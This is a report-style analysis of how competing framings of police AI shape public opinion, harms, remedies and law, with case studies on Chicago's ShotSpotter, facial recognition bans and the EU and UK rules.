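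Attitudes to police AI also depend on who would otherwise make the decision. *Representative Bureaucracy and Attitudes Toward Automated Decision Making* (Miller and Keiser, 2021) compared attitudes to automated decisions and decisions by police officers. Black respondents viewed automation more favourably, relative to officers, when they learned that the police force had few Black members. This is a reasonable response to two bad options, and it does not require believing that software is neutral. It complicates the inherent-racism narrative, because some Black Americans may prefer software precisely because they distrust the police. Their preference might disappear if they learned that the same force had chosen the software's data.

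Schiff, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *Institutional Factors Driving Citizen Perceptions of AI in Government*, varied the institution instead, giving 4,200 Americans descriptions of police AI that differed in three ways. People clearly preferred a local sheriff using AI to the FBI using it. Whether the software predicted crime by the public or looked for misconduct by officers mattered less, and reactions to that depended on politics. Whether the agency had the money and expertise to run the system made no difference, although Chicago's untrained officers and outdated scores suggest that it should.

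These experiments changed the decision-maker, the agency or the target. None gave one group a campaigner's argument and another group a minister's, then compared their views on a ban. They are good evidence that people blame software less than they blame people, but only indirect evidence of how the two narratives affect public opinion. Most participants also read a short invented story once, whereas the public hears these arguments for years, often from people it already trusts or distrusts.

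### What the news blames

Of the 422 people in the Home Office survey who knew that their local police used facial recognition, 49 percent had learned it from social media, 36 percent from television or radio news, 29 percent from newspapers and 29 percent from the police vans.

In *How news media frame data risks*, Nguyen (2023) studied 5,423 articles about AI or big data published by the *New York Times*, the *Guardian*, *Wired* and *Gizmodo* between 2010 and 2021. An automated search for words such as "racism" and "discrimination" found references to bias in 20.4 percent of the articles about AI, about as many as mentioned surveillance (20 percent). References to risks of all kinds became more frequent over the decade, but began to fall in 2020.

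Nguyen also closely read a sample of 100 articles on each main risk. The articles covered four kinds of bias: systems for policing and controlling populations, technology that works badly for some groups, unfair screening and wrong labels. They tended to blame either developers who did not realise how their systems affected different people or government policies with discriminatory effects. Some traced these to the culture of technology companies and others to a longer history of discrimination. Some also said that AI could help overcome human bias. A reader who learns that a developer was ignorant will naturally think of better training or testing, while one who reads about history may doubt that either would be enough. News coverage can therefore be used to argue for both reform and abolition.

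The study is limited as evidence about police AI. It covers AI in general and ends in 2021, and about 15 percent of the risk words it counted were not directly about AI or big data. Nguyen did not ask readers what they concluded, and articles that mention a risk often do so only in passing.

The August 2026 frame analysis by Smith and colleagues is further from policing because it concerns generative AI, which writes text and makes pictures. It contrasts public explanations based on history with research explanations based on datasets. That contrast may still apply to police AI, but the 28 public texts are a small selection. Three of the researchers found them by searching for words such as "Black American" and "generative AI". They sorted causes under two main headings, historical bias and systemic bias, drawn from a first reading of the same texts. The view that careless programming was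 the only problem would have been hard to classify under these headings.

### Thirty people and thirteen uses of AI

The 30 participants in the British workshop run by Jorgensen and colleagues, half of them from the police, had more to consider than a survey question. They spent a day in six mixed groups, with new groups in the afternoon. For each use of AI, a group read a sheet describing a real example, its claimed advantages and its known risks, then agreed on a colour and wrote down its reasons and conditions. The sheets concentrated on racial bias, and the one on hotspot maps described feedback loops and The Markup's findings.

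Some groups ran out of time or declined to choose a colour, so the number of ratings varies:

| Use of AI | Green (low risk) | Amber (with checks) | Red (do not deploy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiting officers | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Reviewing body-camera footage for misconduct | 0 | 4, plus 1 between green and amber | 0 |
| Dashboards that audit bias | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Crime hotspot maps | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Sorting or summarising reports | 1 | 2 | 0 |
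| Scoring a person's risk of reoffending | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Live facial recognition | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Gauging public mood from social media | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Summarising feedback sent to police | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Public chatbot | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Predicting who will become a victim | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Transcribing or translating calls and interviews | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Advising whether to continue an investigation | 0 | 2 | 3 |

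The organisers counted a use as rejected if its average rating was worse than amber. By that measure, the groups rejected individual risk scores, predictions of who will become a victim, and advice on whether to continue an investigation. Two groups gave the risk scores no colour. The four that marked them red objected to the idea itself, and one worksheet read "bias issues are still baked into this". Participants also doubted that a score would stop anyone reoffending. They suggested using the same sort of data instead to ask what would help a person not to reoffend, such as housing, work or rehabilitation.

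Hotspot maps have a similar problem with their data, but the groups treated them differently. They approved of planning where to send officers but objected to relying on arrest records and to judging success by the number of arrests. They wanted broader data and thought other public services could use the maps too. They wanted police not to use live facial recognition for minor offences such as cannabis use, to publish where they used the cameras and what happened, and to consult local people. They also saw that a biased watchlist or a badly chosen location could make accurate software unfair. The organisers thought this discussion was more refined than the others because British police had put a lot of effort into explaining their rules and publicising results. Those efforts framed the discussion, though they may also have given participants facts they needed.

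The table marks the risk scores red but not the maps or the cameras, which fits neither narrative. Someone who thought police AI was inherently racist would have marked all three red, and someone who thought it was a neutral tool would have had no reason to reject the scores on principle. The groups mostly asked whether a tool worked, whether it would bring real benefits, and whether Black people would share in them. They also compared AI with existing practice. One group wrote on its worksheet that police recruitment was "a dumpster fire, even before AI", but it and other groups still doubted that software would fix the problem.

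The concerns about race were often more specific than either narrative, and some were about too little protection as well as too much policing. One group discussing the prediction of victims wrote that "Black women are seen as less vulnerable", so software trained on past cases might underestimate the danger they were in. Another group, which marked transcription red, worried that cultural misunderstandings would harm Black witnesses.

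The workshop cannot show how police and community members differed, because each mixed group gave a single rating. The organisers noticed that some community representatives were hesitant at first because they lacked technical knowledge, while police officers with no more knowledge spoke confidently. Every group also discussed the uses in the same order, so views on an early one may have affected the rest. Even so, the police officers did not obviously push the results towards approval. According to the organisers, the groups accepted more uses of AI than 40 police practitioners did in a similar Scottish study, in which officers disliked individual risk scores and facial recognition.

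A larger limitation is that most participants were already engaged with police efforts on race. The organisers acknowledge that some of the communities most harmed by policing see such engagement as the wrong strategy and would oppose the tools instead of rating them. Ziosi and Pruss found people in Chicago who rejected crime prediction outright, so the inherent-racism narrative has supporters beyond campaigners, though neither study shows how many. Jorgensen and colleagues also warned police forces, companies and policymakers against using the results to justify adopting a technology.

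## Which harms and remedies does each framing bring forward, and which does it leave out?

When Ziosi and Pruss interviewed people in Chicago about the same evidence of bias, some rejected crime prediction outright and others wanted more of it. Of the 18 interviewees, seven worked for community organisations, six were researchers, and five worked in or around government, including two police officers. The interviews centred on an algorithm that a University of Chicago team published in 2022 and that no police department was using.

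### What the Chicago algorithm found

The developers divided the city into squares about 1,000 feet across and trained a model on three years of reported violent and property crimes. They left out drug offences because police records of them may be biased. The model then forecast crime about a week ahead through the following year. When a day with a crime in a square was compared with a day without one, the model gave the day with the crime a higher risk score nearly nine times in ten.

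The developers then used the model to study the police. When they raised its crime rate by 10 percent, predicted arrests rose in wealthier neighbourhoods and fell in poorer ones. They attributed this to police having too few officers to respond everywhere and favouring richer areas at the expense of poorer ones. They found a similar pattern without the model. Reported crime in Chicago rises by roughly the same proportion everywhere between late winter and summer, but arrests per crime rose in wealthier communities and fell elsewhere.

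This is evidence about wealth rather than race, though the two overlap in a city as segregated as Chicago. It is also indirect, because the developers had data on arrests but not on where officers were. Arrests might fall in a poor area for other reasons, such as witnesses no longer cooperating. The bias they described was too little enforcement in poor neighbourhoods, while campaigners usually complain of too much. The developers recommended allocating police by need, but worried that people would use their results to justify more enforcement in Black and Latino areas. It is hard to see how a city could allocate police by need without some increase in enforcement there.

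### One finding, six uses

Ziosi and Pruss sorted the interviewees' responses into six kinds: reform, reaffirm, reject, reveal, reframe and repair. Reformers wanted police to distribute patrols better. One researcher said that people in violent neighbourhoods ask for more police, and that these places are "both over- and under-policed at the same time". A police officer saw no bias to correct and thought the evidence reaffirmed what police already did. "We're there because the data says that's where we need to be," he said.

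A community leader who works with former prisoners rejected the algorithm entirely. "It just cannot be neutral," the leader said, adding that the people harmed would be people who looked like the leader. Others wanted to reveal what police do by collecting their own data on officers, or to reframe crime as a result of segregation and poverty. Some wanted to repair the communities that both crime and policing had damaged. One organiser suggested asking how the information could help build healthy communities instead of how to reduce crime.

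All six responses are compatible with what the developers measured, which was a difference in arrests. The algorithm's results do not show whether arrests protect residents or mostly harm them. If they protect residents, poor areas are short of protection and need more officers, but if they mostly harm residents, a fall in arrests is a relief.

Ziosi and Pruss noticed that many interviewees were either optimistic that AI could transform criminal justice or opposed to it as inherently racist. People at both extremes knew the police at first hand, as officers or as former prisoners. The researchers closest to the algorithm's development were an exception. One of the developers did not want police to use it directly to allocate patrols, although an officer was keen to acquire it.

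The study is good evidence that people can draw all these conclusions, but it doesn't reliably show how common each is. Ziosi and Pruss approached 62 people, found many of them through other interviewees, and quote one officer for most of the optimistic views. They also oppose such tools. They conclude that a response centred on affected communities would leave no room for crime prediction, but many residents of Chicago's most violent neighbourhoods wanted more police technology.

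### From diagnosis to remedy

Many people who reject both narratives hold a third view, that a tool is biased but fixable. Each diagnosis leads to its own remedies:

| Framing | Diagnosis | Remedies its supporters propose | What they tend to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral tool | Officers misuse it, or the rules are loose | Training, usage policies, discipline for individual officers | Where police put the tool, and who chose its purpose |
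| Biased but fixable tool | Skewed data or unequal errors | Better data, new software, audits by race | Surveillance of everyone, poor results, cost |
| Racist by nature | Racism in policing, which the tool extends | Bans, and money moved to other services | Demand for protection in violent areas, and tools that check the police |

In the interviews, officials tended to blame individuals. A county commissioner wanted police officers and judges to attend training on implicit bias (prejudice people do not know they have). A police officer complained of declining professional standards and wanted better leadership programmes. Police agencies make a similar argument after wrongful arrests. For example, a Florida sheriff's office put all the liability for a false facial recognition match on the arresting officer.

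Training officers can help, but it doesn't require anyone to ask why the software forecasts what it does. One of the Chicago developers told Ziosi and Pruss that the team had a general algorithm and needed an impressive problem to try it on. "Why crime? No particular reason," the developer said, adding that there was a lot of data on it. Police had collected that data for their own purposes, which influenced what the algorithm could forecast, and no usage policy for officers would have changed this.

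Supporters of the neutral-tool narrative can reply that purpose and location are also matters of use, so good rules would cover them. The British workshop groups did this when they asked police to publish where they used live cameras and to consult local people. Police can also defend their choice of location. The Chicago officer pointed out that the victims in the areas he patrolled were almost all Black or Latino too. That is a serious reason to send officers there, and his case would have been stronger if he had relied on it instead of on what "the data says".

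### What an audit by race can miss

People who think a tool is biased but fixable have produced much of the best evidence about police AI, including the tests of facial recognition. They also propose involving more people in the design. One organiser told Ziosi and Pruss that residents must help create a system, not just be consulted about it. Another doubted this would be enough, because a Black programmer who had not studied how bias works could also write a biased algorithm. The officer called the Chicago tool's open code "a winner" for accountability, but a developer noted that a private company could copy the code and sell a closed version.

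The best-known criticism of this approach is Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum's *The Seductive Diversion of "Solving" Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which argues that treating bias as a computing problem hides its social causes. They add that solving it may also do harm, because facial recognition that works equally well on everyone makes everyone easier to watch. Their main worry is that fixing a system distracts people from asking whether to build it and who would benefit.

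The Home Office promised independent tests for bias while paying for more camera vans, which fits this criticism quite well. But people who raise bias do not always neglect other concerns. When Essex Police paused its cameras over a racial difference, Big Brother Watch complained about the difference and about mass surveillance in the same statement.

Nabil Hassein, a Black programmer, had gone further in *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition* (2017), which responded to calls for software that recognises Black faces better. He argued that police and others with power over Black people would control the technology for the foreseeable future, so Black people had no reason to want it to process their faces more easily.

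Hassein's argument works best for errors that let people go unrecognised. He might have counted it as a benefit that the old British software missed more Black people at its strictest setting. But at looser settings it put innocent Black women at far greater risk than white people, and leaving the software as it was would not have helped them. His argument therefore supports stopping police from using the technology, but not letting them keep a bad version of it.

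An audit by race also leaves out whether the tool is worth having. The cameras on London's railways wrongly flagged almost nobody, so there was hardly any racial gap, but they did not lead directly to any arrests. One researcher told Ziosi and Pruss that writing an algorithm was "a pretty inefficient way" to decide how to move patrols. Even the enthusiastic officer wondered whether he would have to ask foundations for the money.

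The US Border Patrol's monitoring of drivers shows how much harm a system could do even if it were accurate and treated racial groups equally. The Associated Press reported in November 2025 that cameras across the country were recording number plates for the agency (*Border Patrol is monitoring US drivers and detaining those with "suspicious" travel patterns*). An algorithm flags vehicles based on their origin, destination and route. Agents may then alert local police, who pull the driver over for something minor, such as speeding or an air freshener hanging from the mirror, and question and search them. Deputies searched the truck of one Texan, Alek Schott, after he made an overnight business trip to a town within reach of the Mexican border, and found nothing.

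Suppose such a system watches 100,000 white drivers and 100,000 Latino drivers, and flags 100 in each group, five of whom are smuggling something. The error rates are identical, so an auditor who compared the races would find nothing wrong. Police would still have searched 190 innocent people because they had taken an unusual route, and the system would have recorded the journeys of all 200,000 drivers. Those 190 people could not easily complain about the algorithm, because the officer would have given a different reason for the stop.

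The burden might well be uneven, since most people who live near the Texas border are Latino and a route can be a proxy for race. But proving that would not help Schott, and correcting it would only spread the searches more evenly. The Border Patrol says it uses the cameras to find criminal networks and follows the law. Anyone may watch a public road, and a police officer who noticed a strange pattern of trips would be praised for it, but no officer could remember everyone's trips.

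Auditors have a good reply to these criticisms. Someone whom the software keeps misidentifying needs it fixed now, and the argument over whether police should have it may last for years. A measured racial gap is also hard for a government to deny. The Home Office had to acknowledge the fault in its database software once it had published the laboratory's figures, but it can always answer a general objection to surveillance by pointing to public support. Auditors could also look beyond race and count how many searches found nothing and what each arrest cost. Such an audit of the Border Patrol's system would find plenty wrong with it.

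### Chicago's dispute over ShotSpotter

Gunshot detection is a good test of all three framings because the microphones do not detect race. ShotSpotter's sensors alert police in under a minute. In Chicago they covered 12 of the 22 police districts, according to WBEZ (2024), all on the South and West Sides, where most residents are Black or Latino and most of the city's shootings happen. Critics therefore focused less on unequal errors than on where the city had put the sensors and what happened when officers arrived.

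In March 2021 an officer responding to a ShotSpotter alert shot and killed Adam Toledo, who was 13. That August the city's inspector general reported that fewer than one alert in ten led to evidence of a gun crime. According to South Side Weekly, a later report by the county's chief prosecutor found that 1 percent of alerts led to an arrest. An alert that leads to no evidence may still be correct, because someone can fire a gun and leave nothing behind. But each one sends officers into a neighbourhood expecting to meet a gunman. In 2023 police also reported to the company hundreds of shootings that the system had missed, including one in which someone fired 55 rounds and two men were critically wounded.

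Brandon Johnson promised to cancel Chicago's ShotSpotter contract when he ran for mayor in 2023. OPB's *Chicago will drop controversial ShotSpotter gunfire detection system Portland considered* (2024) quotes his campaign calling the system "unreliable and overly susceptible to human error" and saying it played a "pivotal role" in Adam Toledo's death. He proposed spending the money on tracing illegal guns without stopping and frisking people in the street. As mayor he also argued that the system led to over-policing of Black and Latino neighbourhoods. His case combined all three framings, since supporters of the neutral-tool view usually blame human error, and a better product could fix unreliability.

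Johnson also exaggerated the cost, saying that the city had spent $100 million on "walkie-talkies on a stick" (Hecke, 2026, *Chicago voters to weigh in on restoring gunshot-detection technology*). City records show spending of a little over $53 million since 2018.

The City of Chicago (2024) announced in February that it would turn off ShotSpotter that September. Even as it cancelled the system, the city promised the usual reformist remedies of new police training and a search for other tools. The city's elected police district councils, which represent residents, disagreed about the cancellation. The 12th Police District Council (2024) welcomed "a more community-centered approach to safety". The 8th Police District Council demanded that the city keep ShotSpotter, because the district was short of officers and response times were getting longer. The 8th District's council had collected nearly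 2,000 signatures.

### The Black council members who wanted to keep it

The city council voted 34 to 14 in May 2024 to require its own approval before the city removed the sensors from any ward. Monique Scott, who represents a West Side ward, told colleagues who had voted no that she had to leave to deal with another mass shooting, the fourth since she took office. "This is something my community needs," she said, according to WTTW News' *City Council Votes 34-14 to Endorse Effort*. Jessie Fuentes, who opposed the measure, replied that "the safest communities in our city don't have ShotSpotter". That is true, but it is weak evidence against the sensors because the city had put them where the shootings were.

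In September the council voted 33 to 14 to let the police superintendent sign a new contract without the mayor. Fourteen of 18 Black council members voted for this, according to Chicago Crusader's *Black Aldermen vote to help Chicago keep ShotSpotter*. One of them, Pat Dowell, an ally of the mayor, described a young man who was shot in the early hours three weeks before. Nobody had called the police, and she credited ShotSpotter with alerting them. "It is just a tool," she said, rejecting critics' view that it should be judged by whether it reduces violence. She said it was only ever meant to show police where someone had fired a gun.

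Dowell claimed only that the system sometimes finds a victim whom nobody has reported, though her words could have come from a sales brochure. Supporters had a painful example that autumn, after the system had shut down, when a woman was shot dead on the city's East Side and nobody found her body until the next morning. Jeanette Taylor, a council member who had missed the September vote, told the *Chicago Tribune* that she now planned to oppose the mayor. "We have nothing," she said in the story, which Officer.com republished as *Chicago Mayor Changes Course, Drops ShotSpotter Ordinance Veto*. Johnson gave up his veto but did not restore the system.

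Some of the pressure came from the company, SoundThinking, which hired a public relations firm and a lobbyist, paid a former police superintendent as a consultant, and offered to cut its price by almost half. The lobbyist gave at least $450 to council member David Moore's campaign and helped him write the measure that passed in May. But lobbyists did not create the demand for the system. Another council member, Desmond Yancy, said he was torn about it and voted to keep it because 72 percent of the residents polled in his ward wanted it or something like it.

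Other Black politicians opposed it. Jason Ervin, a close ally of the mayor who had chaired the council's Black Caucus, said the system did not work properly and was no substitute for residents willing to work with officers they trusted. He also thought there was a reason wealthier areas did without it. He said even a salty cracker looks like water to someone dying of thirst in a desert, according to WTTW News' *City Council Votes 33-14 to Again Rebuke Mayor Brandon Johnson’s Decision*.

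### What happened after the sensors went off

Moore had said he had no doubt that removing ShotSpotter would lead to more deaths in his ward. In 2025, the first full year without it, homicides fell by about 29 percent across Chicago and by about 32 percent in the 12 neighbourhoods that had had sensors, according to WTTW News' *Chicago to Test New Gunshot Detection System* (2026). This is good evidence against a large rise in deaths. It does not show that the system was useless, because something else was clearly reducing violence across the city, and such a large fall could easily mask a few deaths that faster help would have prevented.

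Demand for gunshot detection continued after homicides fell. On 3 November 2026, nearly 72 percent of Chicago voters said yes to a ballot question on whether the city should restart technology "that informs first responders when gunshots are detected". The wording did not mention the price, false alerts or Adam Toledo. It may also have made voters think of ambulances, although the city had not used ShotSpotter to dispatch paramedics. A question about sending armed officers to places where there may have been no gunfire would probably have received less support.

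WTTW News' *New Survey Finds Support for Gunshot Detection System* (2026) describes a poll of 1,108 adults that September. Of those polled, 69 percent thought a gunshot detection system would help police respond faster, 59 percent expected it to send them to gunfire that had not happened, and 52 percent thought it would lead to more unjustified arrests, so at least one in five respondents expected both faster responses and more unjustified arrests. Black and Latino respondents were more likely than white ones to support the system and less worried about its side effects.

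For many Black Chicagoans, the shootings in their neighborhoods evidently mattered more than the prospect of police coming to their streets, though the inherent-racism narrative might lead someone to expect them to be the most worried. The poll does not show that they trust the police or think the system treats them fairly, since people can believe that police are biased and still want them to come when someone is shot.

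Abolitionists reply that support for policing reflects the limited options people are given. One community worker, discussing an election in a large American city, told Ziosi and Pruss that many older Black residents were asking for more police because "it's the only tool they know". The Chicago organiser Frank Chapman complained that council members who would pay for ShotSpotter would not fund public housing, help for homeless people or jobs for the young. The ballot only let voters accept or reject gunshot detection, so it could not show whether they would have preferred to spend the same millions on youth jobs.

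This is a fair criticism of the ballot, but the same explanation can also be used to dismiss almost any poll in which Black residents ask for police. It would be more convincing if residents who were offered both options chose the jobs. A youth programme that prevents shootings in five years also wouldn't help someone who is bleeding in an alley tonight. Andre Vasquez, who called SoundThinking "a shoddy business" and voted against it, conceded that "just removing it and not having any answer at all is frightening."

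People who want police AI banned also tend to overlook software that could be used against police misconduct. One research group in the Chicago interviews had trained a simple program on residents' complaints about officers. Official files often reduced a complaint to a minor breach of procedure, but the program grouped similar accounts, which revealed the same tactics recurring in different places and years. The group was sympathetic to abolition, so this objection applies more to the slogan that AI is racist by nature than to everyone who uses that slogan. Abolitionists can also point out that the group worked from residents' own accounts and that police did not control the program. The same software inside a police department might protect officers from complaints.

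Chicago still has no replacement for ShotSpotter. In October 2026 the mayor's office announced a trial of a new system in six South and West Side districts, then halted it after council members objected to testing only one company's product. Joanie Lum (2026) reports in *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement* that on 18 November the council gave the chief procurement officer, Sharla Roberts, 30 days to award a contract or explain the delay. Roberts had said the trials would look at effectiveness, reliability and privacy. If the city also counted the people officers stopped after an alert, and how many of them had done nothing wrong, it could find out whether the unjustified arrests that half of those polled expect are happening.

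## What rules has each framing produced?

Chicago's mayor removed ShotSpotter by letting a contract end, and a later mayor could bring it back with another contract. A law is harder to reverse, and lawmakers have to define which tools they object to and when police may still use them. Many supporters of bans cited racism in policing, but some of the bans that passed would let the technology back in if someone showed it worked without bias.

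### Santa Cruz and Oakland

In June 2020, a month after a police officer killed George Floyd, the city council of Santa Cruz, California, voted unanimously to ban both predictive policing and facial recognition. The Los Angeles Times' *Santa Cruz becomes the first U.S. city to ban predictive policing* (2020) reported that critics linked the technologies to extra patrols in Black and brown neighbourhoods and to false accusations. The mayor, Justin Cummings, argued that if policing is biased, the data behind the forecasts will be too, according to KQED's *Are California Police Departments Quietly Backing Away from Predictive Policing?*

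That argument supports a permanent ban, because no vendor can supply clean records from a biased police force. But the *Surveillance Technology Ordinance* (2020) lets the council approve either technology if it finds that the technology meets peer-reviewed research standards, protects civil rights and "will not perpetuate bias". Route Fifty's *Santa Cruz bans predictive policing* (2020) reported that PredPol said it supported the evidence requirement. The requirement posed little risk to the company in principle, since its Los Angeles trial had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

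The condition about bias is harder to apply because the ordinance does not define bias, and a forecast that is fair by one measure can be unfair by another. Depending on how strictly it reads the condition, a council could reject every product or approve almost any of them.

The ordinance covers any software that makes predictions about past or future crime, whether about places, offenders or victims. Read literally, that might include an ordinary hotspot map. Staff who receive an unrequested forecast or face match do not break the law if they log it and the city publishes the log. Anyone injured by a violation can ask a court to stop it after giving the city 90 days to fix it.

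The ban changed little in practice, because Santa Cruz police had stopped using predictive software in 2017, when Andy Mills became chief. Mills supported the ban, but his reason was close to the neutral-tool narrative. He said that forecasts could have been effective if officers had used them to work with residents on solving problems, but that the department had used them only for enforcement.

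Oakland went further than Santa Cruz in January 2021. Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021) prohibits predictive policing and biometric surveillance by the city, with no exception for proven tools. The EFF, a digital rights group, welcomed the ban, saying Oakland was the largest city to prohibit predictive policing and the first to also have a law requiring permission for other surveillance technology. But Oakland's definition leaves out software that only maps past crimes, so police can still choose where to patrol using hotspot maps drawn from the same records that critics of prediction call biased. In the Baltimore simulation, the hotspot map often had a larger racial gap than PredPol.

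### Which bans lasted

About 18 American cities had banned police facial recognition by the end of 2020, and five more did so in 2021, according to Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police*. No city passed a ban in 2022 or 2023. Reuters' *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (2022) attributed the reversal to rising crime and more lobbying by developers. Virginia lifted its ban on local police use in July 2022, a year after approving it.

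San Francisco, Boston, Portland, Santa Cruz and Oakland have kept their bans on facial recognition, but several cities' bans have gaps. In The Markup's *Police say they can use facial recognition despite bans* (2021), a police spokesman in Madison, Wisconsin, said officers could use results from businesses. Easthampton, Massachusetts, allowed results from other police forces but not from businesses. The *Washington Post* reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. These bans probably reduced searches, but a resident could still be arrested because of another agency's match.

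New Orleans has the best-documented case of a ban that failed to control the police. In December 2020, its council banned facial recognition, predictive policing and two other kinds of surveillance. A month earlier, it was revealed that the police were using facial recognition despite having denied it for years, according to The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing*.

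When violent crime rose, supporters of the technology asked the council to reconsider. Civil rights groups replied in EPIC's *NOLA Coalition Letter Supporting FRT Ban* (2022) that such tools disproportionately harm people of colour, citing NIST's 2019 tests among other evidence. In July 2022 the council voted 4–2 to let police request face searches when investigating violent crimes, Police Magazine (2022) reported. The ACLU of Louisiana claimed in *ACLU Louisiana issues statement after New Orleans City Council reverses surveillance* that both the police and the sponsors had admitted they had no evidence the change would reduce violence.

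*Politico* later obtained the department's records for roughly the first year. Police had run 15 searches, 14 of them for Black suspects. Nine searches found no match, three of the other six returned a wrong match, and police made one arrest. That is too few searches to prove bias, but the results offer little evidence that facial recognition would help much with violent crime.

Meanwhile, Project NOLA, a nonprofit run by a former police officer, had put more than 200 cameras with facial recognition around New Orleans. *Project Dystopia* (Agaro, 2025) describes how it sent officers live alerts about people on its lists, which the 2022 ordinance did not allow. Police made at least 34 arrests after these alerts and reported none of them to the council, according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans debates real time facial recognition legislation*. Public records laws did not apply to Project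 NOLA because it was a private organisation.

Michigan Public (2025) reported that the police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, paused the alerts in April 2025 because they might break the law, though she considers live facial recognition valuable. Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025) reported that in September 2025 Oliver Thomas withdrew a proposal he had sponsored to legalise wider use. The ordinance did stop the alerts, but only two years after they began.

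Milwaukee's police chief, Jeffrey Norman, banned his department from using facial recognition in February 2026 without a vote. *Public outcry over facial recognition technology leads Milwaukee police to ban it* (Holmes, 2026) describes a hearing where residents testified for hours. Some cited error rates for Black people, but much of the testimony was about the federal immigration crackdown and who else might obtain the city's data. Police had been negotiating to give a company 2.5 million booking photographs in exchange for its software. Norman's ban lasts only until the department finishes writing a policy, and his chief of staff still called the technology useful. The police union objected that limiting the technology shifts danger onto residents and officers.

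*Trump Wants "Model Cities" With High-Tech Police* (Ludwig, 2026) reports that New Orleans also refused to join a $300 million federal grant programme for high-tech policing in September 2026. Opposition that started with concerns about racial bias now includes people who mainly distrust the federal government, and a more accurate algorithm would not reassure them.

### The European Union's ban on profiling

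Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has banned the use of AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction is "based solely on" profiling or an assessment of their personality. Profiling means automatically analysing information about someone to judge or predict things about them. The preamble gives nationality, place of birth, home address and level of debt as examples of what police must not rely on alone.

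The justification in the preamble is the presumption of innocence, the principle that people should be judged on what they have done. This reasoning resembles Dorothy Roberts's objection to treating people as members of a risky class, and it applies even if the score is accurate and has the same error rates for every race.

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a wider ban that would have included predictions based on location. EU governments and the Parliament later agreed on a narrower text that covers only risk assessments of individual people. A map of likely burglaries does not assess anyone in particular, so it falls outside the ban. The European Commission's guidelines add that police could still break the law by using such a map to rate a particular person's risk because of where they live. The ban does not prevent police from sending extra patrols to that person's neighborhood.

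The Act treats the main police tools very differently:

| Tool | Rule |
|---|---|
| Prediction of a person's offending from profiling alone | Prohibited |
| Assessment of a suspect already linked to a crime by verifiable facts | Allowed, usually with duties for high-risk systems |
| Map of likely crime locations | Outside the ban and not normally high-risk |
| Live facial recognition in public | Prohibited for police, with exceptions |
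| Retrospective facial recognition | Allowed as high-risk, often with outside authorisation |

The word "solely" in the EU's ban on profiling lets a police force keep a risk score if it also relies on facts about a particular crime. A determined force might add a weak fact to a score it would have acted on anyway. The duties for high-risk systems, such as checking training data for bias and keeping records, are meant to limit that. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone those duties for police tools from August 2026 to December 2027, but left the ban on profiling in place.

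Police may use live facial recognition to look for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. A country must first pass a law allowing it, and a court or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must ask for it within 24 hours. Liberty recommends the same for Britain.

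Companies that break a ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But each country decides how far to fine its own public authorities, so a police force might pay nothing. There is little public evidence yet that European police have given up a tool because of the ban. A month after it took effect, Hungary's parliament let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended prohibited Pride marches. Lawyers argued about whether this counted as live use, and the ban's reach depends heavily on how that term is defined.

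### Britain's plan

Britain does not yet have a specific law on police facial recognition. Police rely on general powers and on laws about data protection, human rights and equality. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled under those laws that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because it had never checked whether its software was biased by race or sex. The judges held that the force had a duty to check, but they did not find that the software was biased.

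The ruling probably changed practice, since South Wales Police and the Metropolitan Police later commissioned the National Physical Laboratory's tests of their live system. But the same equality duty applied to searches of the national database, where police kept using the older, biased software for years. Courts can enforce a duty only when someone brings a case, and most people whose photographs come up in a search never learn of it.

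The government's plan of 4 November 2026 would give that job to a watchdog. The Home Office's proposed law would let police use facial recognition only when they believe wanted people could be in an area. Independent testers would have to check any technology for bias by age, gender and race. In "extreme cases" where a force broke the rules, the watchdog could seek a court injunction to stop it using the technology. A code of practice would set the detailed rules, and another would cover shops and other businesses.

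The plan is also meant to help police use more technology. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) describes a framework that would let police "innovate in a repeatable and consistent manner". Officers who know the rules may feel freer to use facial recognition cameras.

Mandatory testing would address the harm that the old database software caused, if testers used the same setting as police. It would not stop police putting too many Black people on a watchlist or sending the cameras to their neighbourhoods. The requirement that wanted people "could be present" may not help much either, because some of the thousands of people on the list could be in central London on almost any afternoon.

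Big Brother Watch (2026) argued in its submission to the consultation that live facial recognition makes innocent people undergo identity checks without suspicion, so Parliament should prohibit it or at least adopt the EU's restrictions. Testing cannot fix this problem. *Sarah Jones sets new Uk Government Facial Recognition Safeguards for 2026* (Rhodes, 2026) reports that, after the announcement, the group's lawyer Jasleen Chaggar called the practice "fundamentally un-British". The group also objects to the Metropolitan Police's trial of handheld scans, which began before Parliament had seen a bill.

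Liberty's *Demand Limits on Police AI* makes eight demands that cover all police AI:

- openness about its use
- limits on the data police feed in
- independent testing before and after deployment, with a ban on unsafe or discriminatory systems
- a named person accountable for each decision
- training for officers
- a traceable record of how each system reached its result
- a right for people to know about and challenge decisions
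- an independent, well-resourced regulator

Liberty calls predictive policing discriminatory, but most of its demands are for reform, and a system could in principle meet them all. The government's announcement includes independent tests and a regulator. It does not promise to tell people when AI has affected a decision about them, the demand that would have helped people wrongly suspected because of a match. Liberty also wants an independent body to authorise live facial recognition, but the announcement leaves the police to judge whether wanted people could be present.

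The biggest omission from the government's plan is crime prediction. The plan covers biometrics and similar technologies, and its announcement did not mention crime maps or risk scores. JUSTICE (2026), a legal reform charity, had asked for a law based on what a tool does, including whether it profiles individuals or groups. If the plan still leaves out crime prediction when it becomes law, Britain will have a specific law for live facial recognition, which the workshop groups accepted with conditions, but none for the individual risk scores they rejected.

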